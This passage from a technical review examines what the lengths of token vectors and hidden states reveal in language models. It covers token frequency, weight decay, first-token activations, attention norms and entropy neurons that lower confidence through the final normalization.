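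Length can also reveal tokens that a model has hardly trained on. Some of these are "glitch tokens", which make a model behave strangely when they appear in a prompt. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo showed that the lengths of token vectors help find them automatically. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the same signal to estimate how often four open models had seen each of the 256 single-byte tokens. Thirteen byte values can never occur in valid text in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. In all four models, the vectors for exactly these 13 values were still as short as those of unused tokens.

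The length of unused tokens' vectors varies by model. In Qwen3.8-27B the median length was 0.23 for unused tokens and 0.93 for ordinary ones, while in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash the medians were 0.02 and 1.60. In MiniCPM5-2B, all 478 unused tokens had input rows of exactly zero and shared one identical output row with length 0.385. Training could produce a shared output row, because unused tokens get nearly the same gradient updates and weight decay removes the differences between their starting vectors. But the exact zeros in the input matrix suggest that the developers may have overwritten these rows.

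Zhang and colleagues used ordinary tokens of known frequency to work out how to estimate frequency from vector length. For the byte tokens, their estimates agreed with those from public text to within about 12% for MiniMax and a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B. The method works only for part of the frequency range, because length stops rising with frequency beyond some point, which differs between models.

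### The rise and fall in OLMo-1B

After 10,000 training steps, the output rows of an untied version of OLMo-1B show the same turn, while its input rows stay close to their starting lengths. Lopardo and colleagues also examined a tied version after the same number of steps, and its shared matrix had the same curve as the untied output rows.

The tied matrix resembles an output matrix because the output side provides most of its training signal. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. In another run, they multiplied the input gradients by five. This raised the tied matrix's cosine similarity to an untied input matrix from 0.216 to 0.222 and lowered its similarity to an untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small, and each setting had only one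 run.

Why does the curve turn down? In the formula for $\Delta w_i$, frequency multiplies the distance between $\bar y_i$ and $\bar y$. Frequent tokens tend to follow many kinds of text, so their average hidden state should lie closer to the overall average. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured this distance one layer before the end of 14 language models, for tokens that came next at least 50 times in a set of Wikipedia articles. It fell with log frequency in every model, with rank correlations from −0.25 to −0.38. (Sampling error probably adds a little to this, since an average over 50 hidden states is noisier than one over thousands.)

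Under plain gradient descent, the shrinking distance would hardly matter, because frequency varies by many orders of magnitude and the distance does not. With Adam, step size depends much less on frequency, so the shrinking distance could be enough to turn the curve down. This is a plausible explanation for OLMo-1B, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with a different optimizer.

### Weight decay and groups of tokens

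Abrahao also studied what weight decay does to whole categories of tokens. Let category $k$ contain $n_k$ different tokens, and let $\bar w_k$ be the average of their output rows. Decay penalizes the sum of all squared lengths, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_i \|w_i\|^2 = \sum_k n_k\,\|\bar w_k\|^2 + \sum_i \|w_i - \bar w_{k(i)}\|^2,$$

where $k(i)$ is the category of token $i$. The penalty on a category's average row is therefore proportional to the number of different tokens in the category. It makes no difference how often those tokens occur.

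With two categories, Abrahao solves for the resulting lengths exactly. The simplified problem assumes that all tokens within a category are equally common and that context doesn't affect the choice between them. Each category then has a single row, $u_1$ or $u_2$, and predictions depend only on the difference $\Delta = u_1 - u_2$. For a given $\Delta$, training should find the rows with the smallest penalty $n_1\|u_1\|^2 + n_2\|u_2\|^2$. Substituting $u_2 = u_1 - \Delta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $n_1 u_1 + n_2 u_2 = 0$, so

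$$u_1 = \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\Delta, \qquad u_2 = -\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\,\Delta.$$

If one category has 10 tokens and the other has 1,000, the first category's row is 100 times as long as the second's, for any strength of decay and any frequencies.

The condition $n_1 u_1 + n_2 u_2 = 0$ means that the average row of the whole vocabulary is zero. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change the softmax output, so it is weight decay that determines this average. The large category ends up near zero because it makes up most of the average, and the small one ends up far from zero in the opposite direction.

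For three or more categories, the same order usually holds, but the exact ratio does not. In one of Abrahao's examples, the categories make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the text and have decay strengths in the ratio 3:2:1. Their rows have lengths of 1.08, 1.42 and 1.89, so the most common category has the shortest row.

Abrahao tested the prediction on the output rows of four trained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. An algorithm grouped either about 500 frequent tokens or about 25,000 tokens into 10, 20 or 50 categories. In all 24 combinations of model, token set and number of categories, categories with more tokens tended to have shorter rows on average, with a median rank correlation of −0.54. The correlation remained after Abrahao corrected for how often each category's tokens occur. When Abrahao corrected for the number of tokens instead, how often they occur had no consistent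 effect on row length.

This supports the predicted order, but the 24 results come from only four models and are not independent. The two-category formula also predicts that making a category ten times as large should shorten its average row by a factor of ten, but the fitted slopes, from −0.03 to −0.36, imply a factor of only 1.07 to 2.3.

Averaging shortens vectors, and larger categories average over more rows, so averaging could also explain the order without decay. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the effect comes from averaging. The most direct test would be to train the same models without weight decay, which Abrahao has not done. Liu and colleagues did train some small models without decay, but those experiments were about unused tokens.

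### Why studies disagree about the sign

Other studies find that length simply falls with frequency. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its vector's components, which is proportional to the vector's squared length once the mean component has been subtracted. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that tokens with lower generation probabilities tend to have longer output rows. However, its measure of probability is the dot product of the row with the final LayerNorm's bias, which contains the row's length as a factor. If most of these dot products are negative, longer rows will tend to score lower even if length is unrelated to frequency.

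| Vectors | What happens to length as frequency rises | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS word vectors | Rises to about 30 occurrences, then falls | Schakel and Wilson |
| OLMo-1B, output rows and tied rows | Rises to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls | Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B, untied input rows | Stays about the same | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Token vectors of four open models | Rises, up to a point that depends on the model | Zhang and colleagues |
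| Token vectors, measured by variance | Falls | *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* |
| Output rows, with a proxy for probability | Falls | *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* |
| Average hidden states, measured from the overall average | Falls | Abrahao |

As with word2vec, some of these results are compatible because they cover different parts of one curve. In language models, the rare end of the curve also depends on the training recipe. Unused input rows have almost no length in OLMoE, about a quarter of the normal length in Qwen3.8-27B, and a normal length in tied models. The correlation between frequency and length could therefore have different signs in two models trained on the same text.

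For output rows, the common shift makes the sign ambiguous even within one model. Consider again a model that ignores context, and suppose its constant hidden state has length 1. The component of each output row along that hidden state must equal the token's log frequency plus a constant, and the constant can be anything. (Real models also store frequency along particular directions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), for example, finds that frequent tokens have higher values in a few dimensions of the unembedding matrix.) If the rows have no other components, three choices of the constant give these lengths:

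| Share of the text | Constant 13.8 | Constant 9.2 | Constant 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001% | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

All three sets of rows give the same predictions. But length rises with frequency in the first column, falls and then rises in the second, and falls in the third.

Weight decay tends to produce row lengths something like those in the first column, because it pulls the average row toward zero and most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. Adam can have the opposite effect. In Kar's small language model, the average logit stayed at zero under SGD but fell to −47 under Adam and to −16 under Adam with weight decay. When all the logits fall, the constant is smaller, which shortens the rows of frequent tokens and lengthens those of rare ones, as in the third column.

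Subtracting the average row before measuring length removes the effect of the shift, but the result depends on which average is used. A plain average over the vocabulary lies close to the rare tokens, so the frequent ones look long. Weighting the average by frequency, as Oyama and colleagues do in their derivation for SGNS, moves it close to the frequent tokens and makes the rare ones look long.

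## Lengths of hidden states across token types, positions and layers

A transformer's first hidden state contains the token's input vector. *Traveling Words* (2023) found that the longest input vectors in GPT-2 belong to rarely used tokens such as "SPONSORED", and the shortest to common words such as "for", "an", "on" and "in". This agrees with the rank correlation of −0.63 between token count and component variance in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. The lengths average 3.96 with a variance of 0.19, so a typical vector is within about 11% of the average. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, and *Traveling Words* attributes the variation in length to the matrix's output role. This is consistent with Lopardo and colleagues' finding that input vector lengths cluster between 0.8 and 1.0 in OLMo-1B, which has separate input and output matrices.

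The first LayerNorm removes these differences in length. When *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* applied its division step directly to the token vectors, the variance of their lengths fell from 0.19 to 0.00. The vectors still carried information about token frequency. Part of each attention score in the first layer depends only on which token receives the attention, and that part had a rank correlation with token count of −0.68 in one head and −0.31 in another. The scores use normalized vectors, so this information must come from the vectors' direction.

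GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector before the first LayerNorm. Nearly all of the 1,024 position vectors have about the same variance, but the first has a much higher variance and the last a much lower one. LayerNorm divides the sum by a single number, which is unusually large at the first position, so the token vector's contribution is smaller there than anywhere else. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* compares this to an if-then switch. In some heads, the raw score for attending to the first position is negative, and dividing it by a large number brings it closer to zero, which raises it relative to the other scores. The last position vector is probably under-trained, because GPT-2 never has to predict a token after it.

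### How far an update can turn a state

In GPT-2, Llama and most other current models, each attention or feed-forward block reads a normalized copy of the hidden state but adds its output to the original. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\text{RMSNorm}(h_i)).$$

Doubling $h_i$ leaves the block's output unchanged but doubles the vector to which the model adds it. Suppose the update has length $u$ and is perpendicular to a state of length $r$. It then turns the state by an angle of $\arctan(u/r)$. (If $u$ is smaller than $r$, no update of that length can turn the state by more than $\arcsin(u/r)$.) For an update of length 50, this gives:

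| Length of the state | Turn |
|---|---|
| 50 | 45° |
| 400 | 7.1° |
| 3,600 | 0.8° |

In models that normalize the hidden state before each block, later blocks use its direction, and the longer a state is, the less a given update changes that direction. This holds whether or not length is related to frequency or meaning. BERT instead normalizes after each addition, so every state enters the next block with nearly the same length.

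### Attention weighted by vector length

In the late 2010s, researchers often read BERT's attention weights as a guide to which tokens mattered. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that this ignores half of the calculation. At position $i$, an attention head outputs

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $x_j$ is that token's hidden state, and the matrices and bias belong to the head. A weight of 0.6 on a transformed vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3. A weight of 0.1 on a transformed vector of length 5 contributes more, at 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured $\|\alpha f(x)\|$ instead of $\alpha$ alone.

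They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the smaller BERT model, which has 144 heads. Within a head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' length, $\|f(x)\|$, averaged 22% of its mean. BERT's separator token, start token and punctuation marks drew large attention weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Apparently, a head with nothing useful to collect can put its attention on the separator and add almost nothing to its output. This would explain why Kevin Clark and colleagues had earlier found that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

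Frequent words also contributed less. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and $\|f(x)\|$, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Without special tokens, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so the smaller contribution of common words in BERT comes mostly from their shorter transformed vectors.

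Lengths also gave somewhat better results than attention weights in word alignment. Using a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest $\|\alpha f(x)\|$. In the best layer, the error rate averaged over five training runs was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with lengths. The improvement is modest, since the weight-based result had a standard deviation of 3.7 between runs. GIZA++, an established alignment program, had an error rate of 21.0.

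These results are about the length of $f(x)$, not the length of the hidden state $x$. BERT normalizes $x$ just before passing it to a head, so the length of $x$ varies little. In Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's sixth-layer measurements, the stop word "once" has a typical length of 22.2 and "winked" 22.0. The transformed vectors vary more because a head's matrices stretch some directions and shrink others. A short $f(x)$ for a common word therefore mostly reflects the direction of its hidden state. Longer $f(x)$ vectors do count for more in the sum, but this doesn't mean that BERT stores frequency in the length of $x$.

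### The first token

In many language models, the hidden state of the first token becomes far longer than any other, so researchers have to treat it separately. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured hidden state lengths in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 text sequences in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). At layer 3, the length of the first token's state rose from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions.

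They then replaced the division in every LayerNorm with division by a fixed number, fine-tuning the model as they went so that it could adapt. In the resulting model, the first state's length stayed between about 300 and 500 at all layers, much like the states at other positions. The loss on held-out web text was 2.764, against 2.739 for a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place. GPT-2 Medium can therefore predict text nearly as well without an extremely long first state. (The fine-tuning included a penalty for uneven lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.)

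The first token's hidden state becomes unusually long because of its position rather than the word itself. When Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary token at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed extreme values in a few components. The tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose input vectors had barely changed from their initial values. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This moves its state toward a direction that an early feed-forward block strongly amplifies. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports amplified activations hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those of other tokens. Blocks near the end of the network add values of about the same size with the opposite sign, so the state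 returns to a normal size before the final normalization.

Between those two points, the state is so long that other blocks barely change its direction. Sun and colleagues found that after normalization, the amplified states of different tokens were nearly identical in Llama 2 7B, with cosines close to 1. The length of the first state therefore carries almost no information about the word at that position. It also doesn't make the token contribute more through attention. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* cites a measurement in GPT-2 Medium in which the first token's value vector, the transformed vector that a head passes on, was 19.4 times shorter than average. Many heads give this token a large share of their attention, but it contributes little to their output, as with the separator in BERT.

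Leaving out the first position does not always remove the extreme values, because periods and newlines can develop them too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) searches each model for the position with the largest activations because it isn't always the first.

The size of the extreme values also depends heavily on a model's architecture and training. When Sun and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation was 3,818 with the standard recipe, 12,275 without weight decay, and 153 when they replaced normalization with a function that limits each component separately. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.4 in all three. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared models with and without gated attention, which lets a model scale down a head's output. The largest component was 378 with gating and 17,536, on the first token, without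 it.

### Other tokens and the last layers

For the remaining tokens, lengths can be meaningfully compared only within one layer of one model. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the average length grew by a factor of 3.1 to 8.8 over the five layers measured, and at each layer the states in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in Llama.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues measured the lengths of hidden states while Qwen3 and Llama 3 models answered questions (*The Tell-Tale Norm*, 2026). Average length was fairly steady through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in about the last quarter. States were longer when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. In late layers, words that direct an argument, such as "if" and "but", had notably long states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length indicates how intensively a model is reasoning.

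They also compared length in the last quarter of layers with the entropy of the final output. The rank correlation was between 0.63 and 0.67 in three Qwen3 models and 0.52 in Llama 3 8B, so longer hidden states went with less confident predictions. The correlation can be positive because the final normalization removes the length before the model computes its logits. If length multiplied the logits, the correlation would be negative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that important tokens need larger gaps between logits and therefore longer states, but this is hard to reconcile with the result because larger gaps would mean lower entropy.

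The evidence about reasoning is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out the features that were more active when the model wrote out its reasoning. The activations of these features had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 with the length of the hidden state. But both the activations and the length rise toward the end of the network, which alone would produce a correlation across layers. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the squared activations of all the features add up to roughly the squared length of the state, so the two are linked mathematically. Their main theorem assumes that reasoning adds a component roughly perpendicular to the rest of the state, and adding a perpendicular component always makes a vector longer.

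Zhang and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by intervening on the hidden states. In the last quarter of the layers, they multiplied unusually long states by 0.1 and, for comparison, did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on reasoning problems fell severely when the long states were shrunk, and much less when the random ones were. The positions with long states clearly matter, but the model also tends to spread probability over several words at these positions, so a disturbance there may more easily change its output. Shrinking states of ordinary length at equally uncertain positions would help to separate the effect of length from that of uncertainty.

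Zhang and colleagues also used hidden-state length to choose among several answers to the same question, and the chosen answers did better than the average answer. Their score adds up the lengths over all tokens in an answer and all layers from a third of the way up. The sum grows with the number of tokens, so it favours longer answers even if every hidden state has the same length.

### Information gain in a language model's output

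Oyama and colleagues extend their result for SGNS to any network that ends in a softmax. Let $u$ be the vector that a language model multiplies by its output rows $v_{w'}$, and let $b_{w'}$ be a bias for each token. (Many models have no such bias, which is the same as setting it to zero.) Then

$$p(w'|u) = \frac{e^{u \cdot v_{w'} + b_{w'}}}{\sum_{w} e^{u \cdot v_{w} + b_{w}}}.$$

This is the exponential family from the derivation for static vectors, with $e^{b_{w'}}$ in place of the noise distribution. The same steps give

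$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(u) \approx \|G^{1/2}(u - \bar u)\|^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(u)$ is the divergence of the model's output at one position from the unigram distribution. The baseline $\bar u$ is now the average of $u over all positions in the training text, and $G$ is again the covariance matrix of the output rows. So this claim is about single predictions in context, unlike the SGNS result, which was about words.

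To test it, Oyama and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through four models. They doubted that any hidden state would reproduce the unigram distribution exactly, so they used the state whose output came closest as the baseline $u_0$. They measured each state's information gain relative to the output at $u_0$. The table gives the share of variation that a straight line explains, first for the plain squared distance $\|u-u_0\|^2$ and then for the squared distance after whitening (rescaling by $G^{1/2}$, as the theory requires).

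| Model | $R^2$, plain distance | $R^2$, whitened distance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

For SGNS vectors on text8, the plain squared length had an $R^2$ of 0.831, well above that of any of the language models. Whitening, which should improve the fit, made it much worse in BERT and RoBERTa and hardly changed it in Llama 2. Oyama and colleagues consider the relation approximately linear overall, but acknowledge that it is less distinct than in SGNS and that the effect of whitening is not clear-cut.

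They also report uncentred correlations, which range from 0.81 to 0.98, but the $R^2$ values are a better guide because uncentred correlation is high for almost any two positive quantities. For example, if two unrelated quantities each have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, their uncentred correlation is $1/(1+0.3^2) \approx 0.92$.

One likely reason for the weak fit is that the approximation holds only near the baseline, as with the two-word vocabulary, and a language model's predictions are often far from it. If a model is certain that the next token is $t$, its information gain relative to the unigram distribution is the token's self-information, $-\log p(t)$, which depends only on how rare $t$ is.

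### A distance that measures an angle

The vector $u$ in this theory is the one that meets the output rows, and in all four models it has just come out of a normalization. Suppose first that normalization gives every state exactly the same length $r$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and the baseline $u_0$, then

$$\|u-u_0\|^2 = r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2\cos\theta = 2r^2(1-\cos\theta).$$

Since $r$ is the same for every state, the distance between two states depends only on the angle between them. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 components, $r^2$ would be 768. The squared distance is then 206 at an angle of 30°, 768 at 60°, 1,536 at 90°, and at most $4r^2$, or 3,072. The "norm" in this version of the result is the length of the difference between two states, which measures how far apart their directions are.

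The learned gain and bias make the lengths somewhat unequal, so the formula is only approximate. But doubling the hidden state before the final normalization would still have almost no effect on its information gain or on its distance from the baseline, with or without whitening.

SGNS does not normalize word vectors, so a vector can grow longer without changing direction, and its length can carry information that its direction does not.

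## How entropy neurons lower confidence through the final normalization

When one part of the last hidden state gets longer, the final normalization shrinks the other parts. If the lengthened part has no direct effect on the logits, the model's prediction becomes less confident. In many language models, a few neurons in the last layer lower confidence this way.

A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward block. Neuron $i$ has an activation $a_i$, a number that depends on the hidden state, and an output weight vector $o_i$ that is fixed after training. It adds the vector $a_i o_i$ to the residual stream. The last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons.

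### Long weight vectors with little effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is" and found some neurons that were active on nearly all of them. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. They passed each such neuron's output weights through the final normalization and the unembedding matrix (the logit lens) to see which tokens it promoted. The weight vectors were exceptionally long, but the resulting distributions were closer to uniform than those of other neurons. Katz and Belinkov suggested that these neurons add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream and named them "regularization neurons", but did not test this by intervening on the activations.

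Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found such neurons independently. Weight decay penalizes long weight vectors, so they reasoned that a neuron with a large norm must be useful enough to justify the penalty. Most of the neurons with the largest norms were uninteresting, and many only marked the start of a text. But one neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium replica had the 15th largest norm in the model and the most even effect on the logits of any neuron.

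Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher activations, the divisor in the final normalization grew sharply and the output's entropy rose, while the correct token mostly kept its rank. The effect resembled raising the temperature, and they called the neuron an entropy neuron.

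A neuron one layer earlier had output weights that pointed almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation made the divisor smaller and the model more confident. A replica of GPT-2 Small contained a pair of neurons whose output weights were even closer to opposite.

These interventions show what the neurons can do at activations the researchers chose, which may differ from what the neurons do on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy, and suspected that the true mechanism was more complicated.

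### Why all the logits shrink together

Stolfo and colleagues explained the effect in June 2024. Suppose the last hidden state is the sum of two perpendicular parts, $v$ and $n$, and the unembedding matrix $W$ maps $n$ to zero. To keep the formula short, we can use RMSNorm without $\epsilon$ and multiply each column of $W$ by the matching component of the learned gain. This step, known as folding, leaves the logits unchanged. They are then

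$$z = W\,\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(v+n)}{\|v+n\|} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;Wv}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2+\|n\|^2}}.$$

The vector $n$ has dropped out of the numerator but not out of the divisor. Compared with a hidden state that contains only $v$, every logit is multiplied by

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2+\|n\|^2}}.$$

If $n$ is as long as $v$, this factor is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The table shows how the logits (4, 2, 0) change as $n$ gets longer.

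| Length of $n$ relative to $v$ | Factor | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.55, 0.29, 0.16 | 0.98 |

Adding a short perpendicular vector $n$ to $v$ barely changes the logits, because squared lengths add. If $n$ is a tenth as long as $v$, the logits shrink by only 0.5%. This helps explain why the entropy neurons in GPT-2 have such long output weight vectors.

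A small addition shrinks the logits more if the hidden state already has a component in the neuron's direction. If that component is half as long as $v$, lengthening it by a tenth of the length of $v$ shrinks the logits by 4%, about eight times as much as when there is no such component to begin with.

A neuron can also raise confidence by cancelling part of an existing component. For example, suppose $v$ has length 30 and the existing component is 40, so the whole state has length 50. A neuron that contributes −20 reduces the length to 36 and multiplies every logit by 1.39. A contribution of −40 removes the component, and the factor reaches its maximum of 1.67. A contribution of −80 reverses the component's sign but leaves its size unchanged, so the logits return to their original values.

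This arithmetic could explain the exceptions that Gurnee and colleagues saw. If the existing component points against the entropy neuron, a higher activation first shortens the hidden state and lowers entropy. The arithmetic also suggests why opposed pairs are useful, since GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17 and a single neuron can therefore push strongly in only one direction.

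### Which vector keeps its direction

An entropy neuron changes the length of the logit vector, which has one component per token, but not its direction. In the example with a factor of 0.71, the vector goes from (4, 2, 0) to (2.83, 1.41, 0).

When $n$ is as long as $v$, the hidden state turns by 45° toward the directions that the unembedding matrix $W$ maps to zero, and it becomes 41% longer. Normalization then gives it the same length as any other state, so the lower confidence comes entirely from the change in direction.

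So the length of the hidden state before normalization can affect confidence, but only through $n$, the part that $W$ maps to zero. Lengthening only $v$ makes the prediction more confident, while lengthening $n$ makes the state longer and the prediction less confident. The effect of $n$ might contribute to the positive correlation between length and entropy in the late layers of Qwen3 and Llama 3, although that correlation doesn't show which part of the state was longer.

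An entropy neuron shrinks all the logits together, except for the part of each that comes from LayerNorm's learned bias $b$, because LayerNorm adds $b$ after the division. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* writes each GPT-2 logit as the sum of a part that depends on the normalized state and a fixed part, $w_t \cdot b$, where $w_t$ is token $t$'s row of the output matrix.

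Because LayerNorm's bias adds a fixed part to the logits, scaling down the variable part can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose the logits (4, 2, 0) consist of a variable part (5, 1, 0) and a fixed part (−1, 1, 0). Multiplying the variable part by 0.71 gives logits of about (2.5, 1.7, 0), which keeps the tokens in the same order. At a factor of 0.5 the top two tokens tie, and below that the second one ranks first. As the divisor grows, the output approaches the distribution set by the fixed part, which need not be uniform. RMSNorm has no bias, so Llama models don't have this complication.

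### Directions that barely reach the logits

The explanation requires directions that $W$ maps almost to zero. To look for them, Stolfo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition,

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are $d$ perpendicular directions of the hidden state, each of length 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$, on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, is the length of the logit vector that direction $v_i$ produces:

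$$\|W v_i\| = \sigma_i.$$

Before the calculation, they folded in the gain and subtracted the average row from every row of $W$, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply around the 755th of 768 and are close to zero from there on. The hidden state can therefore change in about a dozen directions with hardly any direct effect on the prediction. These directions make up the matrix's effective null space, where "effective" means that the singular values are small rather than exactly zero. The matrix has far more rows than columns, so its shape does not force it to have a null space. Stolfo and colleagues examined six entropy neurons in the last layer and found that the output weights of all six lay almost entirely within the effective null space.

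Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout encourages this null space to form. Dropout sets random components to zero during training, so a model does better if it stores the same information in several places. The columns of the unembedding matrix may then partly duplicate one another, which would make some singular values small. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of small models and examines the null space rather than the neurons, so it doesn't show that entropy neurons need dropout.

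The null space may have other uses too. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In Llama 2 13B, some parts of the attention and feed-forward blocks had weights suited to writing mostly into these directions, even in the first layer. Cancedda linked the dark directions to the large share of attention that many heads give to the first token. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) examines whether these directions, at later tokens, are connected to how a model uses its context.

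A small singular value therefore doesn't mean that a direction is unimportant. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the same point in its title. One way such directions can affect a prediction is through the divisor, since any component along them adds to the length of the state.

### How researchers find the neurons

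Researchers identify entropy neurons from the model's weights, using up to three measures. The simplest is the norm of the output weights, $\|o\|$. Another is the variance of the neuron's effect across the vocabulary:

$$\text{LogitVar}(o) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_t \cdot o}{\|w_t\|\,\|o\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine between the neuron's output weights and the output row of token $t$. For example, a neuron that promotes tokens for years has a high cosine with a few hundred tokens and a low one with the rest, so the variance of its cosines is high. If the variance is close to zero, the neuron favours no token over any other.

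The remaining measure is the share of the neuron's norm that lies in the effective null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^\top o\|}{\|o\|},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the smallest singular values. A $\rho$ of 0.9 sounds as if only a tenth of the vector were left outside the null space. But the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so the part outside has $\sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 0.44$ times the neuron's norm.

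The value of $\rho$ also depends on how many directions count as null. Stolfo and colleagues used 12 in GPT-2 Small, where the drop in the singular values gives a natural boundary, and the lowest 1% in other models. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) counted 40 in GPT-2. A random 768-component vector has a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768} \approx 0.13$ with 12 null directions and $\sqrt{40/768} \approx 0.23$ with 40. A value near 1 is far above chance in both cases, but intermediate values from different studies are not directly comparable.

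Norm is the least reliable of the three measures. Tighidet and colleagues stopped using it as a criterion after finding that, in Llama 3 8B, neurons with low logit variance and a high $\rho$ had shorter output weights than other neurons. This is consistent with the mechanism because a neuron adds its output weights multiplied by its activation, so short weights can still produce a long vector if the activation is high. But the weight decay argument that led Gurnee and colleagues to their discovery would not have led them to these neurons.

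Entropy neurons are rare by any of these criteria. Tighidet and colleagues selected between 0.7 and 2 of every thousand last-layer neurons in five models, which came to 12 neurons in Phi-1.5. They picked as few as possible, so these figures don't measure how many neurons have a weaker form of the effect.

Entropy neurons seem to persist through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) ranked neurons by a ratio of norm to the logarithm of LogitVar in base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each comparison, the two versions shared eight to ten entropy neurons, with nearly the same ratios.

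### Freezing the divisor

Measures based on weights show that a neuron could act through the final normalization. To find out how much of its effect on real text actually does, Stolfo and colleagues compared two ways of removing the neuron's influence. Let $x$ be the last hidden state, $a$ the neuron's activation and $\bar a$ its average over a sample of text. Replacing the activation with its average gives

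$$x' = x + (\bar a - a)\,o.$$

In the ordinary version of the test, the model normalizes $x'$ as usual, and the average absolute change in loss is the neuron's total effect (TE). In the other version, the numerator comes from $x'$ but the divisor still comes from $x$. The change in loss that remains is the direct effect (DE), which doesn't pass through the divisor. The quantity of interest is

$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}.$$

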